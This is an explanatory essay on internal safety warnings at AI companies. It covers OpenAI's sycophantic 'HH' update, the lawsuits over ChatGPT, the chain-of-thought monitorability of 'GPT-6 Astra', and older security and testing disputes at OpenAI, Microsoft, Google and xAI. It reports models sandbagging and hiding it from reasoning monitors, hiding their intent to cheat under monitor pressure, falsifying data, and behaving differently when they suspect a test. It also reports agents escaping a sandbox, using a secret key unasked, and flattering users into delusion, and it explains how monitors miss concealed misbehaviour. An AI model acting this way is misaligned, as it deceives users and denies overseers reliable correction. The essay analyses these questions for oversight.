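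In March, before HH reached the public, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this put the behaviour "on our radar". The emails came from users, so they don't count as internal warnings, but they gave managers a reason to take a complaint about excessive validation more seriously a month later.

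A much earlier warning came closer to predicting the harm. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested one of its models and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance when asked about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She thought it was risky to let Replika, an app for creating AI companions, use the technology. Krueger later told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was right about vulnerable people, but the 2020 dispute was over who should be allowed to use a model, not over using thumbs-ups as a reward.

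OpenAI has also not published how often its Model Behavior team thought a new version felt off, though it can check this in its records. A team whose job is to judge tone might find something wrong with nearly every candidate. If so, managers could learn little from its complaint about HH.

Even a vague complaint could have justified a short delay. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it would probably have lost little by waiting a week. Staff could have used the time to ask HH for opinions on bad ideas and count how often it praised them. Anthropic had already developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI was working on its own. If the test had found no problem, the company could have launched with more confidence.

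### Did the new launch rules work?

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, based on testers' judgement or indirect measurements, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before every launch and include tests for sycophancy. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, in an "alpha" phase. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

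Under these rules, the doubts about HH could have stopped the launch. But OpenAI did not say how strong doubts must be to stop a launch, or who decides when testers have doubts but the numbers look good, so a manager who trusts the numbers could follow the procedure and still approve the model.

In the April post, OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it used their feedback in training, and to train models explicitly to avoid sycophancy. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared it with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health issues but could not pick up harmful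 patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI says it has since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, which would be about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Times gives no matching figure for GPT-4o, so the estimate doesn't show whether the share had fallen.

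This suggests that OpenAI became better at measuring and reducing sycophancy. It is weaker evidence for the rule about testers, because that rule matters only when test results look good but testers are still uneasy. The Times doesn't describe a launch that OpenAI stopped because testers were uneasy despite good results. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers raised concerns, but their concerns were about security, and safety problems could already block a launch before May 2025.

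The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He said the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Daily use was among the measurements that had favoured HH, though the goal doesn't mean that anyone broke the new rules.

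### What the lawsuits allege

People who say that ChatGPT harmed them or their relatives have filed many lawsuits against OpenAI. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued in San Francisco, alleging that the chatbot had drawn him deeper into "a dark and hopeless place" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Raine had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before the April update was available, so the update cannot explain how those conversations started.

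Seven more suits followed in November 2025. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI first launched GPT-4o in May 2024, about a year before the dispute over HH. If the plaintiffs mean that launch, they are alleging different warnings, and Model Behavior's doubts about HH don't confirm them.

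In February 2026 a San Francisco court agreed to coordinate twelve cases as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. Five of the eight cases described in the original request involve deaths, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT has a "sycophantic design" and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate safety testing. The law on such claims is unsettled, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). For example, product liability generally covers products, but OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a service.

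Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and his estate alleges in a federal suit that ChatGPT fed his delusions. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg rejected an early challenge to the suit and let it continue alongside a state case brought for his mother's estate, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He ruled only that the two cases were different enough for both to proceed, and did not decide whether ChatGPT caused the deaths.

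The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces another plaintiff's complaint, in which she alleges that an automated system deactivated the account of a man who was stalking her and that an OpenAI employee restored it the next day. No court has tested this claim yet, but if it is true, the employee reversed a correct automated decision. The case is a useful caution against concluding from HH that companies should always trust human judgement over automated checks.

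Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general filed suits on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that these suits present sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. The story of HH only partly supports this claim. It suggests that OpenAI valued frequent use enough to discount its testers' doubts, but the company withdrew HH within days, which it would probably not have done if it had wanted that much flattery.

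The families' lawsuits were still under way on December 1, 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. If their lawyers obtain the messages from the Slack channel, the public may learn how specific the testers' warning was.

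## What are researchers warning about models whose reasoning is harder to read?

Some safety researchers fear that models will do more and more of their reasoning where nobody can read it, and that dangerous behaviour will then go unnoticed. This warning is about how developers design and train models, whereas the testers who disliked HH were judging a finished model. Events supported the testers' judgment within days, but nobody knows yet whether the researchers are right, so readers can decide in advance what would count as evidence for or against the warning.

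The best-known early statement of this warning is the July 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. It wasn't an internal warning. Korbak and co-author Wang then worked for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, and co-author Balesni worked for Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was also a co-author, so the company's leadership knew the argument more than a year before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model now at the centre of the dispute.

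### Why readable reasoning helps

A language model can do only a limited amount of reasoning in a single step of computation. To solve a harder problem, it writes down an intermediate result, reads it back and continues, much as a person does long multiplication on paper. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, and in a transformer, a long enough chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last has to pass through this written text. Korbak and colleagues infer that a model planning something complicated, such as sabotage that its developers won't notice, would probably have to write some of the plan down.

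On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning without needing to. That still helps a monitor, but training can change this tendency more easily than it can change how much the model can work out without writing.

A model's written reasoning is also informative because developers usually score only the final answer. A model that has learned to make its answers look helpful has therefore had less pressure to make its reasoning look innocent. Sometimes the reasoning is the only evidence of misbehavior. For example, a model that deliberately does badly on a test acts just like one that can't do any better.

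Innocent-looking reasoning is not strong evidence that a model is safe, because a model can leave things out of its written reasoning and some harmful acts take little thought. Korbak and colleagues do not claim that this written reasoning is complete.

### How training can make reasoning less useful

In 2025 Bowen Baker and others at OpenAI tested what happens when a model is penalised for writing things like "let's hack" in its reasoning. They had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model that was learning to code and sometimes cheated, and it caught far more cheating than a monitor that saw only the model's actions. They then made GPT-4o's verdict part of the model's training score. A little of this pressure improved the model's behaviour. With too much, the model still cheated at a significant rate but stopped writing that it intended to.

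The reason is that a monitor can penalise only the cheating it detects. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task earns 3 points on average, cheating earns 10, and the penalty for reasoning that reveals the cheating is 8. Open cheating then earns 2 points, less than honest work, so the penalty appears to work. But cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention still earns 10, and if the model ever happens to do this, training will reinforce it.

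Less direct training pressures could also make reasoning harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues note that rewarding short reasoning could teach a model to skip steps that a monitor needs. Training the final answers to look good might also affect the reasoning, because largely the same internal numbers produce both. They also worry that even if developers read the reasoning only to find and close loopholes, this could, over many training runs, favour models whose reasoning reveals less. Leaving the reasoning alone would not guarantee that it stays readable either, because rewarding only correct answers does not specifically encourage a model to keep writing ordinary English.

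A new architecture, such as recurrent depth, can have a similar effect without any change to the scoring. In *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma*, Olson compares this design to a factory in which a product passes repeatedly through a few workstations instead of once through many. The model sends information through the same layers several times before it writes anything, so it can reason further in each step and needs to write down less of its reasoning. This makes a smaller, cheaper model more capable. Taken to the extreme, the design would lead to the neuralese that Balesni wants developers to avoid.

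*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes two properties that a model's written reasoning can lose. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains the reasoning behind the answer. A model can write in clear English and still leave out important parts of that reasoning.

### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

Some evidence from before Astra was reassuring. An OpenAI-led study gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks with instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Shivam reports in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* that the models followed these instructions in between 0.1% and about 15.4% of cases. Models that can't control their wording in this way probably can't keep a plan out of their reasoning either.

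OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on September 3, compares how often Astra and two predecessors followed instructions about their reasoning, using passages of similar length (750 to 1,250 tokens, which are words or pieces of words). Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of passages, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In one case, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. The question only required recalling a fact, so the example doesn't show that Astra can work through a difficult problem while writing about something else.

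However, Astra can solve harder mathematics problems than Sol without writing out its reasoning. AISI found that Astra had a 50% success rate on problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

When nobody tried to make Astra evade anything, a monitor that read only a model's reasoning usually got less information from Astra's than from Sol's. The main cause was that Astra's reasoning was shorter and more often almost absent. When OpenAI compared longer reasoning of equal length, most of the gap disappeared, but not all of it. In one set of health questions, a planted opinion from the patient shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the opinion.

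The results were more alarming when OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. Testers instructed it to answer badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor of its reasoning caught this on fewer than 11% of the affected questions, compared with nearly all for Sol. Part of OpenAI's everyday monitoring system caught almost none of the deliberate failures by either model, so that weakness is older than Astra. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

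In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system because it rarely did so unprompted. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning, without asking it to hide anything, Astra wrote less and the monitor missed some of the attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack.

OpenAI also looked for hidden reasoning by asking the models to secretly solve difficult maths problems during a coding job. Astra could solve the problems, but a monitor that saw everything always noticed. OpenAI takes this as a sign that Astra can't conceal long reasoning inside ordinary text, and that the danger may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs little reasoning. A post on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, calls these claims unjustified. Failure on one set of tasks can't prove a general inability. Even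 if OpenAI is right, the limit is less reassuring because AISI's result suggests that the range of things Astra can do without written reasoning has grown a lot.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it seemed better behaved. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But a monitor raised those flags, and a model whose misbehaviour is harder to see will also receive fewer. This objection isn't decisive, because Astra's actions were on average easier to judge than Sol's, and the serious cases OpenAI describes, such as using a secret key without asking, were visible in what the model did.

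A test by Apollo avoids the problem because it counted false entries directly in the data. Astra falsified entries in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol did so in 36 of 100. That is a large improvement, but Apollo doesn't treat low rates like this as substantial evidence of good behaviour. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and it may behave differently when it doesn't treat the situation as a possible test.

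### Did a new architecture cause the decline?

Two days before the release, the news site The Information reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had built Astra with recurrent depth. In *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, as saying that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

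Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4, released in 2023, could do little in one step. If Astra's computation is at most twice as deep, Astra must still write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. Pachocki didn't deny that Astra used recurrence, and when Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to Pachocki's post. His figure suggests that Greenblatt's description is too strong for Astra alone. It does less to address the fear that a first step toward less readable reasoning will make the next one easier.

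On September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Sam Altman to ask what OpenAI had done to find out whether "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" would affect oversight, and why it had released a less monitorable model weeks after the Hugging Face attack (Blumenthal, 2026). He wanted answers by September 24. He cited a public post by Korbak, who still worked at OpenAI, for the claim that Astra was less monitorable.

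The senator's questions were good, but parts of his letter go beyond the evidence. He wrote that technical changes had made Astra "more prone to deception". OpenAI had found that Astra was better at concealment, mostly when testers asked for it, and that it misbehaved less often in simulated work. The decoy test gives his claim some support, because Astra became less open in that test just from being told about the monitor. Nothing published at the time showed that the architecture was responsible.

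OpenAI said it was "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not explain Astra's greater control over its written reasoning. It was also fairly confident that it had not directly scored that reasoning to any significant extent. The control had grown during reinforcement learning, and the company was still investigating why.

A larger study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), followed on November 10. Its 15 researchers, including Korbak, who had contributed before he left, found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve a model's ability to reason without writing. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes.

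This is compatible with what OpenAI said in September, which was about control rather than silent reasoning, because an architecture could increase silent reasoning without explaining control. Critics of recurrent depth may have been right to worry about it but considered only part of the problem. If better pretraining alone lets a model reason more without writing it out, a developer could avoid every unusual architecture and still end up with a model that is harder to monitor.

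The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. They describe silent reasoning and control over the text as imperfect proxies for how easily a model can be monitored. Inc. Russia reports one reason for caution: in some tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors. Still, the company's chief scientist has now endorsed the central prediction, so the disagreement is mainly about how to respond.

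### What should developers promise?

After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Balesni and Wang said in their October letter that the company "must preserve the monitorability of frontier models". A commenter quoted by thezvi credits the three with working towards a monitorability standard for several companies.

They want a joint commitment because readable reasoning can be expensive. According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a fairly small model with long written reasoning can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, which adds up over millions of requests. A company that accepted this cost alone would give its rivals an advantage. OpenAI may not be the only company tempted to avoid it. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше*, relaying The Information, reports that Anthropic and Google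 DeepMind have discussed similar designs.

OpenAI agrees that the industry needs such a commitment. In the statement printed by The Indian Express, it said monitorability had "long been a core piece" of its research and that it continued to invest significant resources in it. But it doesn't want safety to depend on readable reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes alignment, the model's own tendency to behave as intended, as the primary way to prevent harm, and monitoring as an additional layer of protection.

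Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes monitoring that also has several layers. Probes first look for patterns in the model's internal activity. Other models then read its reasoning and tool use, and AI investigators can go through the whole record before deciding whether to call a person. When OpenAI replayed the July attack through this system, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. This is a good argument for layers, but those agents discussed their plans openly, so the replay can't show how well the system would work on agents that didn't.

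In the system card, OpenAI also promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It gave no figure for the limit and said it would explain its approach in the coming months. thezvi argues that OpenAI would have expressed strong support for the three researchers' requests whether or not it meant it. That is fair, and a numerical limit that the company could visibly exceed would be more convincing. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company describes the model as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. Monitors that also saw its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

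On November 22 Pachocki made a more concrete proposal, supported by Altman, that developers agree on common limits and not exceed them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a stated milestone, such as a successor to reasoning monitors. According to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*, the limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (lower is better). *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures OpenAI published for its own models, on a logarithmic scale, as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for more recent models. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

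Comparing companies this way is difficult in practice because, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 100 units. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their errors per token are 1.0 and 0.8, and the second looks more advanced when it isn't. Developers could avoid this by measuring error per character, and Pachocki said that the limits should also use other measurements.

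The three researchers want developers to keep models monitorable, while Pachocki's plan would let written reasoning become less useful as long as something replaced it before developers crossed the next limit. His own study gives him a reason for this. If ordinary progress makes reasoning harder to monitor, a developer could keep a strict promise to preserve it only by slowing that progress or accepting higher costs. Korbak and colleagues had themselves warned that unconditional commitments to protect written reasoning might rule out better safety methods. The plan's weakness is that the replacement doesn't exist yet, and until the companies agree on a limit, nothing obliges them to wait for it.

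### What would confirm or weaken the warning?

The researchers predicted that reasoning would become harder to monitor, and for Astra it already has. More seriously, they claim that monitors will therefore miss real misbehaviour that matters. So far the main evidence for this comes from tests in which someone told the model to misbehave, to hide what it was doing, or both.

An incident would clearly confirm these warnings if a monitor read the model's reasoning and found nothing wrong, but server records, another company or a later investigation showed that the model had broken the rules. The July attack doesn't qualify, because the agents hid so little. If anything, it shows how much information a developer could lose when reasoning becomes harder to read.

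One incident would not show how common the problem was. To measure that, a developer could collect cases it had found without using the model's reasoning, and count how many the reasoning monitor had also flagged. The warning would look right if the monitor had flagged 45 out of 50 cases for one model and only 20 out of 50 for its successor. It would look exaggerated if the count stayed near 45 over several generations, even as the models gained more control over their written reasoning. The cases would have to be similar in difficulty, and the developer would have to publish them.

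A fall in the number of alarms would be weak evidence of safety, because models could be either behaving better or hiding bad behaviour better. Fast alarms on known incidents are more informative. Business Today reports that in September a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. OpenAI's system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This is some evidence against the fear that monitoring is already failing. However, reaching the internet leaves traces that don't depend on the model's reasoning, and a model that quietly did poor safety research would leave far fewer of them.

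The warning would also be weaker if OpenAI reversed the trend, as it says it is trying to do, and later models became easier to monitor without becoming less capable. The same would be true if tests designed by people outside the company showed that probes of internal activity catch planted misbehaviour that reasoning monitors miss. Apollo has agreed to examine whether the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert OpenAI's safeguards would be detectable, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If Apollo finds that it would be, the case for demanding that models keep their reasoning in words will be weaker, at least for the models it tests.

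## What became of earlier warnings at OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI?

The dispute over readable reasoning is too recent to settle, but enough years have passed to check older warnings against what happened. The easiest way to compare them is to ask what each warning was about, who gave it, what the company did, what happened afterwards and whether the concern was about training. As with the Hugging Face attack, a warning gets credit only for predicting what it described. Evidence that the company treated the person badly doesn't show that the warning was right.

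### Could outsiders get at OpenAI's secrets?

Some OpenAI employees were complaining about security even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. According to the Reuters report carried by NDTV, they were bothered that OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared store, where anyone with access could read the details of projects unrelated to their work. Much of the research documentation was on Slack and GitHub, a site for storing code. Some of those who complained came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

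OpenAI replies that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls. It also says the shared store does not contain the model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

In July 2026 three researchers from Hacktron AI, a security firm, broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached some internal systems, including the shared code store. This matched employees' earlier complaint that outsiders could get in fairly easily, though the complaint may have become truer with time. The researchers used one of Anthropic's AI models, and AI agents can now quickly search a code store whose complexity may once have deterred attackers.

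OpenAI has since done much of what the employees wanted. It has restricted access to sensitive work. In August 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources, the executive now in charge of securing its internal systems moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced a further "security sprint". In the post, reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, the company offers up to $172,000 to people who report exceptional flaws.

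In the Reuters report, three people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its sandboxes, and that employees often modified them without always testing the changes. This sounds like a forecast of the Hugging Face attack, but the danger they described was that outsiders could get into the sandboxes, whereas in July the agents got out. The report also doesn't say that anyone had raised the sandbox problems with managers beforehand. OpenAI says it now reviews these tools regularly.

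### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Aschenbrenner titled his 2023 memo "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises his account from a June 2024 podcast. He considered the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies from stealing its model weights or most important algorithms. He showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to some board members. The board pressed the company's leaders about security, he says, and human resources gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

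*Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2024), a reprinted New York Times article, describes the best-documented incident from 2023. Early that year, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a staff discussion forum, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told employees in April 2023 and informed the board, but did not tell the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

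The accounts disagree about the order of events. Aschenbrenner says he wrote the memo a few weeks before the incident, while the Times says he sent it to the board afterwards. Those could both be true. But OpenAI says it had dealt with the incident and told the board before he joined the company, in which case he can't have written an internal memo before it. There may have been two incidents, or somebody may have misremembered. The order matters because a memo written before a breach would be better evidence of foresight than one prompted by it.

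OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. He says the company told him he would have received only a warning if not for the security memo. OpenAI's main official reason was that he had leaked information by sharing a safety and security document with outside researchers. He says he had removed anything sensitive from it, and that OpenAI could point only to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI about as capable as people at most tasks), by 2027 or 2028. Thezvi's *OpenAI #8* reports that he also said human resources had called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive, and that he admitted he could have been more diplomatic.

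An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company appreciated his concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation". She also disputed his description of its security. These accounts of the dismissal contradict each other, and the records that would show who is right are not public. Either way, how OpenAI treated him is poor evidence about whether China could steal its technology.

The 2023 breach and Hacktron's intrusion support his view that OpenAI's controls were weak, but they don't show that China took anything. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing AI secrets on China's behalf, so the threat is real for companies like OpenAI. There is no known Chinese theft at OpenAI, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because a successful spy might never be noticed. The public therefore can't tell whether his main claim is true.

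### Jan Leike and the missing computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems that might one day be smarter than all humans combined. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" over the next four years. Less than a year later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to this, according to six people familiar with its work. OpenAI's leaders also routinely rejected the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets.

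The promise was vague, which makes it hard to judge whether OpenAI kept it. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. On the most natural reading, it had promised the team 20 units over four years. If it spread them evenly, the team should have had about 4 units by the time OpenAI disbanded it ten months later. If most of the computing power was to come in the fourth year, 1 unit might have been enough. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team which schedule applied. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had not yet broken its promise in May 2024, although disbanding the team meant that the team could not receive the rest.

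OpenAI did not comment for Kahn's article. That summer, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), a group of senators asked the company whether it would honour the pledge. OpenAI replied that it would continue to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). That promise is easier to keep than the original pledge, because safety-related research can include much more than the problem the Superalignment team was supposed to solve.

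Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He then wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggling for computing power. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* quotes his broader concern that OpenAI needed to spend much more effort preparing for the next generations of models and was not on course to get this right. Within OpenAI, the team had expressed this warning through repeated requests for chips.

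Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work as models became more capable, and that it was fine if this delayed releases. According to Kahn, they put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. Someone who held that view could refuse chips for Superalignment without being indifferent to safety. Still, OpenAI had created the team to work on future models and had used the pledge to show how serious it was.

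Other employees had similar worries. In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety", and he later said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. By August 2024, only about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained, according to Kokotajlo's count in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). The departures suggest that the concern was sincere, since people rarely give up such jobs lightly, but they don't show that it was correct. Goldman notes that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun considered the fear of AGI overhyped, and Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone who left.

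Leike's complaint about a shortage of computing power is well supported. His larger fear, about controlling a system smarter than all humans, can't be judged yet because nobody has had to do it. The Hugging Face attack exposed failures of security and monitoring, two of the areas he wanted OpenAI to work on. But he named eight areas, including "safety" as a whole, so a later failure was almost certain to fit one of them.

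Developers often use people's ratings as the reward in reinforcement learning. The team wanted to replace this method because people would be unable to judge the work of a model much smarter than themselves. That was a claim about a training method and a way it could fail, but Leike's complaint was about the resources for the team's research rather than a particular training run.

### A single week to test GPT-4o

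Days before Leike resigned, OpenAI released GPT-4o. The release was the first major test of the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for checking whether a new model could help cause a catastrophe. A Washington Post article reprinted in the Sun Journal reports that testers squeezed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. Three people said that some of the safety team felt pressure to hurry because leaders had already set a launch date, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

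A member of OpenAI's preparedness team gave a more favourable account. He said he had seen in April that time would be short, and had agreed a fallback with Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that it had already tested. His team practised for weeks and arranged human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. He considered a week sufficient but admitted that the timing had been squeezed, and said the team later decided not to do it that way again. OpenAI denied cutting corners and promised more time in future.

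The fallback was sensible but would have helped only if a hurried test could still find the danger. OpenAI rated GPT-4o low risk in three of the framework's four categories and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion. The *GPT-4o System Card* also describes testing by outside experts in fields such as biology, cybersecurity and child safety.

The employees were right that the process was rushed, and OpenAI more or less agreed. This doesn't mean the model was dangerous. Many of the employees expected it to pass the tests, and the kind of catastrophe the tests covered has not followed. The sycophantic update of April 2025 can't vindicate the employees either, because it came almost a year later and involved a different version of the model and a problem these tests didn't measure.

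In a 2026 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Murati later described a separate dispute about safety review. She said that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Her testimony carries some weight because it was under oath, but it concerns whether a review was required and provides little evidence about whether a week was enough for GPT-4o.

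### Chatbots at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, using a model from OpenAI. That June, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft before the launch to move more slowly, because the model needed more training to reduce inaccurate or bizarre answers. Within days of the launch, the chatbot was insulting and threatening users, and it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said very long conversations could confuse the model, and limited their length.

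OpenAI was Microsoft's partner and supplier, so this warning was internal only in the loose sense that it came from an adviser. It was still one of the best predictions on record, and it described the kind of failure that soon appeared. It concerned training, at least in the sense that the model hadn't had enough, but it didn't identify a training method that was causing the problem.

According to the New York Times in April 2023, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft had written the year before that the technology behind a planned chatbot could spread disinformation, weaken critical thinking and erode the factual basis of society. Bing's strange behaviour was a different problem, so it doesn't support their warning. The effects they warned of are so broad that it would be difficult to attribute them to one product.

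The same Times article reported that in March 2023, two Google employees whose job was to review AI products recommended against releasing Bard, the company's chatbot, because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from their assessment. She told the Times that reviewers weren't supposed to decide whether to launch an experiment, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions in the assessment and added more risks to it. Google released Bard that month as a limited experiment with warnings about its accuracy.

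Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that other Google employees who tried Bard had also criticized it. One called it a pathological liar, and another said its scuba diving advice could lead to serious injury or death. The reviewers were right about inaccuracy. Bard made things up after its release, as chatbots of that period generally did, and Google acknowledged this in its disclaimers. There is no well-documented case of Bard's advice causing the injuries employees feared, although the disclaimers may have made people more careful.

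### Image generators at Microsoft and xAI

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, began testing the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his own time in late 2023. CNBC reported in March 2024 that he had found that it produced violent and sexualised images, sometimes in response to harmless requests. He raised this inside Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI because the product used OpenAI's image model. He then wrote to lawmakers, the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards.

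Microsoft said it had proper channels for such reports and was committed to addressing employees' concerns. Both Microsoft and OpenAI had disputed an earlier claim by Jones that he had found a way around their safety filters. But CNBC produced similar images itself, and Microsoft blocked several of the requests after the story appeared. Jones was mostly describing a failure he had already seen, which is easier than predicting one. Anyone at Microsoft could have checked his warning by entering the same prompts. He proposed better safeguards and a more suitable age rating, so his warning was about release, not training.

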